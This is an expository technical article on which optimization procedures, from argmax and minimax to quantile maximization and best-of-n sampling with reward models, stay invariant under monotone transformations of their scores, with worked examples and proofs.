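# Which Optimization Procedures Are Invariant to Monotone Transformations of Their Objective

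## What it means for an optimizer to depend only on order

An optimization procedure searches a set of options, such as engineering designs, moves in a game or possible replies from a language model, for one with a high *score*. The score is a number that an *objective* assigns to each option. Some procedures use only the fact that one option scores higher than another. Others also use how much higher it scores, for instance when they weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

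Replacing every score with its cube keeps the options in the same order but changes the distances between their scores. A procedure that uses only order will behave as before, but one that uses distances may not. This matters when the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their spacing, as with a reward model, a learned function that scores a language model's responses and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

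### Scores, transformations and a running example

The running example has four options, a, b, c and d, with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Some procedures sample options before selecting among them, and the distribution they sample from is the *reference distribution*. Here it gives each option probability 1/4. The transformation g(s) = s² turns the scores into 0, 1, 4 and 9.

A function g is *strictly increasing* if g(s) < g(t) whenever s < t. Such a function preserves the order of the scores and all ties among them, and "monotone transformation" will mean this unless stated otherwise. Squaring qualifies in the example only because no score is negative. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) point out in *Basic Measurement Theory* that −5 is less than 4, but its square, 25, is more than 16. So g only has to be strictly increasing on the scores that actually occur. It doesn't need a simple formula, either. One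 of their examples sends 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993.

A *positive affine transformation* has the form g(s) = as + b with a > 0. It can change the unit and the zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but it keeps the ratios of gaps between scores. Squaring changes those ratios. In the example, it turns the gaps between neighboring options from 1, 1 and 1 into 1, 3 and 5. No affine map could do this, because sending 0 to 0 requires b = 0 and sending 1 to 1 then requires a = 1, which would leave 2 at 2, while squaring sends it to 4.

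*Ordinal information* is the order of the scores, including ties. *Cardinal information* is the order together with the relative sizes of the gaps. Squaring the scores in the example preserves their ordinal information but not their cardinal information, and other strictly increasing maps can distort the gaps far more. Glasmachers (2017) notes in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* that such a map can make the gain from one option to a better one arbitrarily small or large.

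### Invariance, and a ladder of transformations

A procedure is *invariant* to a transformation if it makes the same choices on the original objective and on the transformed one. A random procedure may choose differently on two runs even when the scores are identical, so the comparison has to hold the randomness fixed. Liefooghe and Verel (2026) do this in *Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes* by fixing the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that the algorithm uses.

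This requirement is slightly stronger than requiring the same probabilities. Suppose a procedure flips a coin to choose between its two best options, and swaps the roles of heads and tails whenever the top score exceeds 5. Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores would leave its probabilities unchanged but could change its choice under a given seed. The difference is harmless because a programmer can always rewrite such a procedure so that, whenever the probabilities are the same, the same seed gives the same choice.

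The idea of classifying scales by the transformations they allow comes from psychology, where a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for years whether sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the question by asking which changes to a scale's values leave it fit for its purpose. His ordinal, interval and ratio scales, together with the difference scale that Suppes and Zinnes describe, form a hierarchy that also applies to optimization procedures.

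| Transformation | Form | What it preserves | Matching scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | s + b | Differences between scores | Difference |
| Positive scaling | as, with a > 0 | Ratios of scores | Ratio |
| Positive affine | as + b, with a > 0 | Ratios of differences | Interval |
| Strictly increasing | Any g with g(s) < g(t) whenever s < t | Order and ties | Ordinal |

Neither invariance to adding a constant nor invariance to positive scaling implies the other. A procedure with both properties is invariant to all positive affine maps, which are the only transformations of utility that preserve preferences in the standard theory of utility under risk. Invariance to every strictly increasing map implies all the other properties in the table.

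Allowing any strictly increasing map, rather than only affine ones, preserves much less. Suppose January was warmer on average than February. Suppes and Zinnes show that this comparison of means holds on any two temperature scales related by an affine map, but a strictly increasing map can reverse it. The median is more stable, because the item in the middle of a list stays there under any map that preserves order. Stevens offers a test for scales that carry less information than an interval scale. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is "not even an interval scale". Squaring the scores in the running example applies the same test to an optimization procedure.

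The set of best options can be invariant to a transformation when the procedure that looks for them is not, even if the transformation only adds a constant. In an unending task with discounted rewards, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. But *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that such a shift made training highly ineffective in a standard implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In that implementation, the updates to the policy and the updates to its estimate of future reward share one limit on their size. The shift produced large errors in the estimate, which caused the shared limit to cut back both sets of updates. The researchers had to give the policy and the estimate separate networks and limits, and to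 retune some settings.

### Why strictness matters

If g satisfies only the weaker condition g(s) ≤ g(t) whenever s < t, it may map two different scores to the same number. Clipping, which replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, does this. With a ceiling of 1, the scores in the example become 0, 1, 1 and 1. Options b, c and d now tie, and a procedure that has to separate them must use its tie-breaking rule.

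No procedure that responds to its scores is invariant to all such maps. In the extreme case, a map sends every score to 0, which makes all objectives identical. A procedure that chooses differently on two objectives must therefore change its choice on at least one of them when this map is applied.

Researchers who trained a single reinforcement learning system on many Atari games clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, because the games award points on very different scales. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) removed the clipping and found that this changed the nature of the problem in some games. In one of them, the clipped agent shoots at anything that moves and ignores the mothership. That strategy happens to earn more points in the long run, so merging reward values did not lower the score there, even though it changed the task the agent was solving.

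Saturation is harder to notice. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is strictly increasing mathematically, but a computer stores its output with finite precision. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so the sigmoids of 7 and 8 both round to exactly 1.

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured the effect on models that rank documents by relevance to a query. For one small model, which used the related softmax function, ties in BF16 were so common that a standard measure of ranking quality could vary by 25.59 percentage points depending on the order of the tied documents. Computing only the last step in 32-bit precision cut this to 1.13 points. The ties also affected which model ranked higher: the small model beat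 a rival by 75.04 to 74.48 under the software's default tie-breaking, but trailed it by 68.38 to 74.22 when scores were averaged over all orders of the tied documents.

A strictly increasing map can also change which option wins if it is applied to noisy readings before they are averaged. Suppose a procedure takes two readings of each option and picks the one with the higher average. Option x gives 1 and 6, and option y gives 4 and 4, so y wins by 4 to 3.5. Squaring the readings first gives averages of 18.5 for x and 16 for y, so x wins. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) raises this problem for search algorithms and proposes comparing the readings pair by pair and averaging only the signs of the comparisons. Strictly increasing maps of the readings then leave the result unchanged.

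The same arithmetic applies to an objective that adds up several parts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rewards that average a judge model's scores over a list of written criteria. With one judge and one dataset, averaging the raw scores put 75.30% of the groups of responses in entirely correct order. Applying a sigmoid to each criterion's score before averaging lowered this to 74.58%, and reducing each score to yes or no lowered it to 31.41%. Much of the drop with yes-or-no scores is probably due to merged values, because such scores create many ties and the measure counts a tie between a better and a worse response as an error. The small loss from the sigmoid could arise without any merging, as in the example with x and y. A claim of invariance therefore has to specify which numbers the transformation acts on.

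### The comparison theorem

A short proof shows that an optimizer is invariant to all strictly increasing maps of its objective exactly when it uses scores only for comparisons. Invariance describes the optimizer's behavior, which one could in principle test map by map, whereas the comparison condition describes what information is used to make the choice.

If two scoring functions s and t put the same options in the same order, with the same ties, then some strictly increasing function g satisfies t(x) = g(s(x)) for every option x. Having the same order and ties means that, for all options x and y, s(x) < s(y) exactly when t(x) < t(y).

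The function g sends each number s(x) to t(x). If two options have the same s-score, neither s-score is smaller, so neither t-score is smaller and the t-scores are equal. Each s-score therefore has only one value under g. If s(x) < s(y), then g(s(x)) = t(x) < t(y) = g(s(y)), so g is strictly increasing. Suppes and Zinnes prove the corresponding result for ordinal scales in the same way, by composing one assignment of numbers with the inverse of the other.

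So far g is defined only on the scores that occur. If there are finitely many options, we can extend it to all numbers by joining the known points with straight lines and continuing with slope 1 beyond both ends. With infinitely many options, an extension may not exist, but invariance does not require one.

Let P be a procedure that takes a list of scores s and a seed r and returns a choice P(s, r). By the theorem, P is invariant to all strictly increasing maps exactly when P(s, r) depends only on the seed and on which option in each pair scores higher or whether they tie.

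A strictly increasing map preserves every comparison, so a procedure that depends only on comparisons and the seed makes the same choice after the map is applied. Conversely, suppose P is invariant, and let s and t be two score lists with the same comparisons. By the lemma, t = g∘s for some strictly increasing g, where g∘s means applying g to each score in s. Invariance gives P(t, r) = P(g∘s, r) = P(s, r), so P makes the same choice for both lists.

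Under the theorem, a program may subtract one score from another and still be invariant, provided that only the sign of the difference affects what it chooses. The theorem also implies that an invariant procedure can distinguish few cases. Four options can have infinitely many score lists, but Liefooghe and Verel count only 75 orders when ties are allowed, 24 of which have no ties. For a fixed seed, an invariant procedure on four options is therefore equivalent to a table with 75 rows, one for each order.

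The running example tests one list and one map, squaring. A procedure that chooses differently after squaring is not invariant, but one that chooses the same still needs a proof to establish its invariance.

### Procedures that choose their own queries

Many procedures, such as comparison-based search algorithms, query one option at a time and use its score to choose the next, so they never receive a complete list of scores. The theorem extends to them by induction.

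Suppose each new query depends only on the seed, the earlier queries and the comparisons among the earlier scores. Run the procedure on s and on g∘s with the same seed. The first query depends only on the seed, so it is the same in both runs. If the first k queries agree, then g maps the k scores from the first run to those from the second, all comparisons among the scores agree, and query k + 1 is also the same. By induction, both runs make the same queries throughout. Auger and Hansen (2013) use this argument in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* to prove invariance for a family of search algorithms. The tie-breaking rule must also depend only on the seed, the earlier queries and the comparisons, and theirs does, because it ranks equal options by the order in which they were sampled.

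The converse also holds. Suppose the sequence of queries is invariant, and suppose s and t agree in every comparison among the first k options that the run on s queries. The lemma gives a strictly increasing g with t = g∘s on those k options, and because k is finite, g extends to all numbers. By invariance, the run on g∘s makes the same queries as the run on s. The run on t receives the same answers as the run on g∘s for the first k queries, so its first k + 1 queries are the same. Query k + 1 therefore depends only on comparisons among the first k options.

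An algorithm that does not know the scale of its scores may still use their numerical values, so it may not depend only on order. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) considers whether an algorithm facing an unknown strictly increasing g can do better than one that receives only rankings. A deterministic algorithm cannot, because whoever answers the queries can invent g along the way, giving each new option any number that fits the ranking so far. A randomized algorithm that faces one g, fixed in advance, might gather probabilistic knowledge about g from the numbers and exploit it later, but Doerr and Winzen leave open whether this can ever save queries.

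How much an algorithm loses by ignoring the gaps between scores depends on the problem. In one problem, the algorithm must guess a hidden string of n bits. The positions have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, assigned in an unknown order, and each guess scores the total weight of the positions it gets right. With exact scores, the best algorithm needs a number of guesses that grows no faster than log n. Doerr and Winzen prove that with rankings alone, the number grows in proportion to n. If every correct bit is worth one point instead, both versions need on the order of n/log n guesses, so using only order increases the number by at most a constant factor.

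## Maximizing a sure value and maximizing an expected value

The simplest optimization procedure is *argmax*, which looks up every option's score and picks an option with the highest score. It uses scores only for comparisons, so by the comparison theorem it is invariant to every strictly increasing g, as long as its tie-breaking rule depends only on the seed and which options share the top score. In the running example, argmax picks d, which scores 3 before squaring and 9 after.

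To find the parameter value that makes their data most probable, statisticians usually maximize the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to calculate and peaks at the same place.

The theorem applies when g acts on each option's final score. But a score may be an average or a sum, like the averaged readings in the previous section, and g may act on its parts before they are combined.

### Where a transformation can enter

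Suppose an agent has to choose between c for certain and a coin flip between a and d. The coin flip is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 1.5. Option c is worth 2, so an agent that maximizes expected value takes c. Squaring 1.5 and 2 doesn't change the choice, but squaring each outcome's score before averaging does, because the lottery is then worth 4.5 and c is worth 4. Sums over steps or goals behave the same way.

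| Where squaring acts | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished value of each option | c against the lottery | 2 against 1.5 | 4 against 2.25 |
| Utility of each outcome, before averaging over chance | c against the lottery | 2 against 1.5 | 4 against 4.5 |
| Reward of each step, before summing | Steps worth 2 and 2 against steps worth 0 and 3 | 4 against 3 | 8 against 9 |
| Score on each goal, before adding | Scores of 2 and 2 against scores of 0 and 3 | 4 against 3 | 8 against 9 |

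A monotone transformation is always harmless only when it is applied to the final value, after any averaging or summing. A positive affine map of the outcomes also preserves the ranking by expected value, because the probabilities add up to 1 and every lottery gains the same constant. But a positive affine map of each step's reward can change the ranking by total reward when tasks differ in length. For example, one step worth 3 beats two steps worth 1 each, by 3 to 2, but adding 2 to every reward makes the longer task win by 6 to 5. This did not happen in the unending task of the previous section because every policy there collected the constant equally often.

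When an agent adds up its scores on several goals, the scales also have to match each other. Suppose one option scores 2 and 2 on two goals and another scores 0 and 3. The first has the higher total, 4 to 3, but tripling only the scores on the second goal gives the second option the higher total, 9 to 8. Tripling is a positive affine map and preserves the order of the options on each goal, but the choice still changes. To guarantee the same choice, the scores on every goal must be multiplied by the same positive factor, though a different constant can be added for each goal.

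Economists have this problem when they add up the utilities of different people. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare*, discuss health economics, where analysts average the values that people place on states of health. These averages make sense only if a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 on the scale is worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Judging a policy by the utility of the person at a fixed rank, such as the worst-off person, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, doesn't require this assumption. It still requires comparisons between people, so the result is guaranteed to stay the same only if the same strictly increasing map is applied to everyone's utility.

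If an agent knows the score of every option, letting it randomize its choice preserves invariance. Suppose it may choose any probabilities π(x) and wants to maximize the average score Σ π(x)s(x). This average cannot exceed the top score, and it equals the top score exactly when all the probability is on top-scoring options. A strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which options score highest, so the same policies remain optimal. In the running example, the agent picks d with probability 1.

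This depends on the agent being free to choose any probabilities. If its only policies were c for certain and an even mix of a and d, it would face the lottery problem again. The objective must also contain no *regularizer*, an added term that depends on the probabilities, because the agent would weigh differences in score against it.

### Minimax and expectimax

Game-playing programs that look ahead need a rule for moves they do not control. *Minimax* search assumes that an opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program, so it takes the minimum of the values that could follow. *Expectimax* search assumes that chance decides, as with dice, so it takes the average of those values. Both then pick the program's own move by argmax.

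Tanimoto (2018), in *Expectimax Search*, compares a risky move that leads to 0 or 40 with a safer one that leads to 20 or 30. Minimax values them at 0 and 20 and picks the safer move. Squaring the outcomes changes these values to 0 and 400, so the choice stays the same. If a coin flip decides the outcome, the averages are 20 and 25, and expectimax also picks the safer move. But after squaring, the averages are 800 and 650, so expectimax picks the risky move (course slides, University of Washington, 2016).

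Minimax is invariant because min(g(s), g(t)) = g(min(s, t)) for any strictly increasing g, and the same is true of the maximum. By induction from the end of the game, applying g to the final scores therefore changes each position's value from v to g(v). Averages commute with g in this way only when g is affine, and course notes from MIT list affine maps as the only transformations that preserve expectimax choices.

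Games with only two results are an exception. A straight line passes through any two points, so a strictly increasing map of two scores always agrees with some affine map on those scores. A backgammon program that searched to the end of the game and scored only wins and losses would maximize its chance of winning whatever the two scores were, as long as a win scored higher. Programs usually stop earlier and estimate the value of an unfinished game. These estimates take many values, so their spacing matters.

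Assuming the worst can make a procedure independent of scale with little loss in performance. Tanimoto reports results from Pac-Man, with five games for each pairing of a search method and a type of ghost. Against ghosts that moved at random, minimax averaged 493 points and expectimax 503. Against ghosts that hunted the player, minimax averaged 483, while expectimax won only one game and averaged −303. Five games are very few, and the contrast mostly reflects whether the method's assumption about the ghosts was correct, but minimax averaged only 10 points less than expectimax when its own assumption was wrong.

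The invariance of minimax does not extend to games in which players move at the same time and randomize to stay unpredictable. Suppose a program scores 3 if both players choose left, 1 if both choose right and 0 otherwise, and its opponent wants this score to be low. If the program chooses left with probability p, its expected score is 3p when the opponent chooses left and 1 − p when the opponent chooses right. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. Squaring the scores changes the condition to 9p = 1 − p, so the best p falls to 1/10.

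### Why expected value tolerates only affine maps

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed the conditions under which an agent's preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing an expected value. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a version of their theorem with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. Its axioms require that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that these comparisons are transitive. If p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r must be better than q and another must be worse. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two is better.

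An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it assigned a *utility* to each outcome and maximized expected utility. The utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that only these transformations preserve all preferences among lotteries. They do so because they turn an expected utility E into aE + b, where a > 0.

Suppose that the possible utilities fill an interval, and that a strictly increasing g preserves every preference and every indifference between lotteries. Take any two utilities s and t. The agent is indifferent between an outcome worth (s + t)/2 for certain and an even lottery over outcomes worth s and t. After the transformation it must still be indifferent, so

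g((s + t)/2) = (g(s) + g(t))/2.

This is *Jensen's functional equation*, and a strictly increasing g satisfies it only if g is affine. Let L be the straight line that agrees with g at two points in the interval. By the equation, g also agrees with L at their midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. These points of agreement come arbitrarily close to every point x between the original two. Because g is increasing, g(x) lies between the values of L at points of agreement just below and just above x, and these values approach L(x) as the points approach x. So g equals L everywhere between the original points. Since those points were arbitrary, g is affine on the whole interval, and its slope is positive because g is strictly increasing.

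The result does not require a continuous range of utilities. In the running example, b has the same expected utility as an even lottery over a and c, and c has the same expected utility as an even lottery over b and d. A transformation g that preserves these equalities must keep the three gaps between neighboring utilities equal, which squaring does not do.

Choices between lotteries can reveal cardinal information about utility. In *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) considers an outcome z that lies between a worse outcome y and a better outcome x. If U is the agent's utility, the agent is indifferent between z and a lottery that gives x with probability λ = (U(z) − U(y))/(U(x) − U(y)) and y otherwise. This probability is the utility gap between y and z as a fraction of the gap between y and x, so it differs from 1/2 unless z is halfway between them in utility. Any other utility V that represents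 the same preferences over lotteries must satisfy V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y), and so must preserve this ratio.

The theorem is about all lotteries at once, so a particular choice may stay the same under a transformation that is not affine. If we raise the scores in the running example to a power k, the even lottery over a and d overtakes c only when 3ᵏ/2 > 2ᵏ, or k above about 1.71. Squaring the scores therefore changes the choice between them, but raising the scores to the power 1.5 does not.

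### What order alone still settles

Some choices between lotteries stay the same under every strictly increasing transformation, such as when one lottery has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the other. This means that, for every outcome level, the dominant lottery gives at least as high a chance of reaching or exceeding that level. The even lottery over b and d dominates the even lottery over a and c because it offers a higher chance of at least b, the same chance of at least c, and a higher chance of d.

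Dominance is exactly what expected utility still settles when only the order of outcomes is known. Let the possible scores be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ. A lottery is certain to give at least g(s₁), and it adds each further gap with the probability that its outcome gets that far:

E[g(s)] = g(s₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ᵏ [g(sᵢ) − g(sᵢ₋₁)] · P(s ≥ sᵢ).

Because all the gaps are positive, a lottery whose probability is at least as high as another's in every term has at least as high an expected utility for every g, and a strictly higher one if any of the probabilities differ. If each lottery has the higher probability in some term, we can give either one the higher expected utility by choosing a g with a huge gap in a term where its probability is higher and tiny gaps elsewhere.

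In the running example, the order of the options is enough to decide most comparisons. The four options and the six even lotteries over two different options make 45 pairs, and dominance decides 40 of them. The five undecided pairs are b against the a-c lottery, b against the a-d lottery, c against the a-d lottery, c against the b-d lottery, and the a-d lottery against the b-c lottery. In each of these pairs, one alternative is a more spread-out lottery, with a greater chance of a high outcome but also a greater chance of a low one.

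Economists have the same difficulty with averages when they compare two groups using ordered categories. Kaplan and Zhao (2025) discuss Bond and Lang's argument that such data almost never show which group has the higher mean on the underlying scale. Kaplan and Zhao derive conditions under which the data do show that one group is higher at certain quantiles, and these conclusions hold under any increasing transformation of the scale.

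### Maximizing a quantile

Dominance leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. An agent that needs a complete ranking, but trusts only the order of outcomes, can maximize a *quantile* instead of the mean. The τ-quantile of a lottery is the smallest score z such that the probability of getting z or less is at least τ. The median is the quantile with τ = 0.5. (A *quantilizer*, despite its name, is a different procedure, which picks at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution.)

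The τ-quantile of a lottery is the outcome at which the cumulative probability, added up from the worst outcome to the best, first reaches τ. A strictly increasing map g keeps the outcomes in the same order, so it doesn't change which outcome this is. The quantile of the transformed scores is therefore g applied to the original quantile, and comparisons between lotteries stay the same. Manski (1986) used this property in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* to build a theory of choice that needs only ordinal utility.

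Under the definition above, the even lottery over a and d has a τ-quantile of 0 when τ is at most 0.5 and of 3 when τ is higher. A quantile maximizer therefore prefers c when τ is at most 0.5 and the lottery otherwise, both before and after squaring. In expected utility theory, the curvature of the utility function measures attitudes to risk. Curvature has no meaning when only order counts, so in this theory τ measures them instead. Manski shows that agents with a higher τ are more willing to take the riskier of two lotteries.

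An agent with τ = 0 compares lotteries by their worst possible outcomes, and one with τ = 1 by their best. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) derives the whole family of rules from axioms about choice under uncertainty, without assuming known probabilities. Under the central axiom, each action has an event on which it produces its "typical" outcome, and changing the outcomes outside that event must not affect the agent's choices, as long as outcomes better than the typical one stay better and worse ones stay worse. Rostek recommends quantile maximization for careers, letter grades and online ratings, where an expected value would depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the categories.

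Quantile maximization does not explain the best-known departures from expected utility. In an example by Maurice Allais, which Tanimoto also describes, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000) and the second requires the opposite, so no increasing utility function can produce both. Quantile maximization cannot produce both either, because the first requires τ to be at most 0.2 and the second requires it to be above 0.8. Manski did not intend the theory to explain such choices.

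### Is the quantile the only ordinal rule?

Several theorems identify quantiles as the way to summarize a lottery by one number when only order matters. Their main condition is *ordinal covariance*. If a rule assigns the number R(X) to lottery X, then applying a transformation g to the outcomes must transform that number in the same way, so R(g(X)) = g(R(X)). Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proves that this condition, respect for stochastic dominance, and a form of continuity together characterize quantiles. An earlier working paper, *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), shows that its related theorems still hold if covariance applies only to increasing concave transformations, those whose slope never rises. Requiring covariance only for these transformations, which make an agent more cautious, therefore admits no new rules.

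*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) uses only one condition, that R(g(X)) = g(R(X)) for every continuous g that never decreases, including those with flat stretches. Among rules that depend only on a lottery's probability distribution, the quantiles, and only the quantiles, satisfy this condition.

One step of their proof shows why the mean fails. The mean of the even lottery over 0 and 3 is 1.5. Let g(x) = x²/3 between 0 and 3 and g(x) = x elsewhere. This g is continuous and increasing, and it leaves 0 and 3 fixed, so the lottery is unchanged. But g maps 1.5 to 0.75, so a rule that assigned the mean and obeyed the condition would have to assign this lottery both 1.5 and 0.75. The same argument rules out any value strictly inside a gap between possible outcomes.

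The proof must also show that the rule uses the same τ for every lottery. For a lottery spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the rule must return some number p in that range, which is the lottery's p-quantile. A continuous map that never decreases can turn the uniform lottery into any bounded lottery without gaps, and the condition then requires the rule to return the p-quantile of that lottery too. Fadina and colleagues then extend the result to lotteries with gaps.

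The condition must be restricted to continuous maps, because no rule satisfies it for all increasing maps. Take a lottery in which each number has probability zero, and let r be the value that the rule assigns to it. One map sends numbers below r to 0 and all others to 1. A second map is the same except that it sends r to 0. The two transformed lotteries are equal with probability 1, so the rule must assign them the same value. But the condition requires that value to be 1 under the first map and 0 under the second.

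A version of the theorem covers preferences as well as numerical rules. It assumes that every lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome, and that if Y is at least as good as X, then g(Y) is at least as good as g(X). A flat stretch in g may create a tie but must not reverse a preference. The only agents that meet these conditions maximize a quantile, minimize one, or are indifferent between all lotteries.

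Averaging even two quantiles breaks the invariance. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) groups weighted averages of quantiles with the expected value, which is an average over all quantile levels. The 25% and 75% quantiles of the even lottery over a and d are 0 and 3. An agent that averages these two quantiles values the lottery at 1.5 and c at 2, so it prefers c. Squaring the scores changes the values to 4.5 and 4, so the agent now prefers the lottery, as it would if it maximized the mean.

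These theorems leave room for rules other than quantile maximization that use order alone. Manski also studies an agent that maximizes its chance of getting something better than a fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is b, the agent takes c, which is certain to beat b, over the even lottery between a and d, which has a 50% chance. If the benchmark is c, it takes the lottery. Squaring the scores changes neither choice, as long as the benchmark's score is squared too.

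The theorem does not apply to the benchmark rule because the rule assigns each lottery its probability of beating the benchmark. Rescaling the outcomes does not change that probability, so the rule cannot satisfy R(g(X)) = g(R(X)). The rule also fails the assumption about sure outcomes. A sure outcome beats the benchmark with probability 0 or 1, so none is exactly as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of beating it. In *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025) exclude rules of this kind with a separate axiom that different sure outcomes must receive different values.

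Another ordinal rule compares lotteries in pairs and prefers the one that is more likely to give the higher value when both are drawn independently. This rule can produce a cycle. Let lottery A give 2, 4 or 9, lottery B give 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C give 3, 5 or 7, each with probability 1/3. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Strictly increasing transformations preserve these comparisons, so the rule is invariant, but because of the cycle it does not provide the ranking that the theorems assume.

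### The price of ignoring gaps

A median maximizer ignores a 49% chance of disaster. Suppose it can have b for certain or a lottery that gives c with probability 51% and a disaster otherwise. The median of the lottery is c, so the agent takes the lottery, whether the disaster scores 0 or minus a million. It also wouldn't buy fire insurance, because its house probably won't burn down and the premium makes that outcome worse. A lower τ gives more protection, but with any fixed τ above zero, the agent still ignores disasters with a probability below τ. Rostek therefore advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes matters.

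The rule is also indifferent between some lotteries that it should rank. Replacing the disaster in the example with option a leaves the median at c, so a median maximizer is indifferent between the two lotteries, even though the new one dominates the old one. Manski suggests breaking such ties by comparing a second quantile, then a third, and so on. With a suitable sequence of quantiles, the agent always prefers a lottery that strictly dominates another, and the procedure remains ordinal. But the agent compares later quantiles only when the earlier ones tie exactly, so it would still accept the 49% chance of disaster for a slightly better median.

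When uncertainty resolves in stages, taking a quantile at each stage can also give a different result from taking the quantile of the final outcome. Suppose a lottery first selects one of three branches with equal probability. Two branches give d with probability 60% and a otherwise, while the third gives a for certain. The medians of the branches are 3, 3 and 0, and the median of those is 3. But the overall chance of d is only 40%, so the median of the final outcome is 0. A game program that replaced every average in expectimax with a median would be invariant to strictly increasing maps, but it would not always maximize the median of its final result.

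Considering many risks together can make a median maximizer more cautious. A gamble that gains 1 with probability 51% and loses 10 otherwise has a median of 1, so the agent accepts it. If the agent must accept or refuse two such independent gambles together, their total is 2 with probability 26%, −9 with probability 50% and −20 with probability 24%. The median is now −9, so the agent refuses. The online essay *Median utility rather than mean* argues similarly that a median maximizer facing many decisions behaves more like an agent that maximizes the mean.

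This caution depends on adding up results, so the sizes of the gaps between them matter again. If the loss in each gamble is 0.5 instead of 10, the results keep the same order, but the median of the total is 0.5 and the agent accepts both gambles. De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, acknowledge a similar tension in their model of an agent that plans over time. The agent values its future by a quantile, then discounts this value and adds it to the utility of the present. They justify the sum with a separate axiom about preferences over time, because ordinality alone does not justify it.

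## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n options independently from a reference distribution, usually an existing language model. It scores each option, usually with a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Sampling is necessary because a language model can produce far more replies than anyone could score. The method requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

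The n draws depend only on the seed, and best-of-n returns the draw with the highest score. It therefore uses scores only for comparisons, so by the comparison theorem it is invariant to every strictly increasing transformation.

### How rank sets the probabilities

For an option x, let F(x) be the probability that one draw from the reference distribution scores no higher than x, and let F⁻(x) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than x exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower with probability F⁻(x)ⁿ. If no two options tie, best-of-n therefore picks x with probability

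F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For n = 2 it gives these values in the running example:

| Option | Score | Squared score | F | F² | Probability under best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| c | 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 5/16 |
| d | 3 | 9 | 1 | 16/16 | 7/16 |

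Squaring the scores doesn't change F, because the same options score no higher than x before and after. The last column is therefore the same for both sets of scores.

The reference probability of x is F(x) − F⁻(x). Dividing the formula by it shows how much likelier best-of-n makes x:

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(x)ⁿ⁻²F⁻(x) + … + F⁻(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

For d, the factor is 1 + 3/4 = 7/4, which raises its probability from 1/4 to 7/16. If every option has a tiny probability, F and F⁻ are almost equal, so the n terms are almost equal too and the factor is approximately n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, a reply at the median of the reference distribution becomes about 50 times less likely, while one at the 99th percentile becomes about 9 times more likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the exact density n·yⁿ⁻¹ for a reference distribution that is uniform between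 0 and 1. It also identifies the one shape of reward distribution for which best-of-n coincides with KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

If several options tie, the first formula gives the total probability of selecting one of them. If ties go to the earliest draw, the tied options share this probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Because the factor depends only on rank, anyone who can sample from a model can estimate the factor by counting how many fresh samples score below a given reply. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to evaluate best-of-n without knowing the probabilities of the model's replies. Standard methods for predicting the effect of a new policy from old data need those probabilities, which companies often don't reveal when they sell access to a model.

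### Divergence from the reference distribution

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a distribution π is from the reference distribution p. It is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over samples x from π. Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against this divergence, because a small divergence suggests that a model has kept its other abilities.

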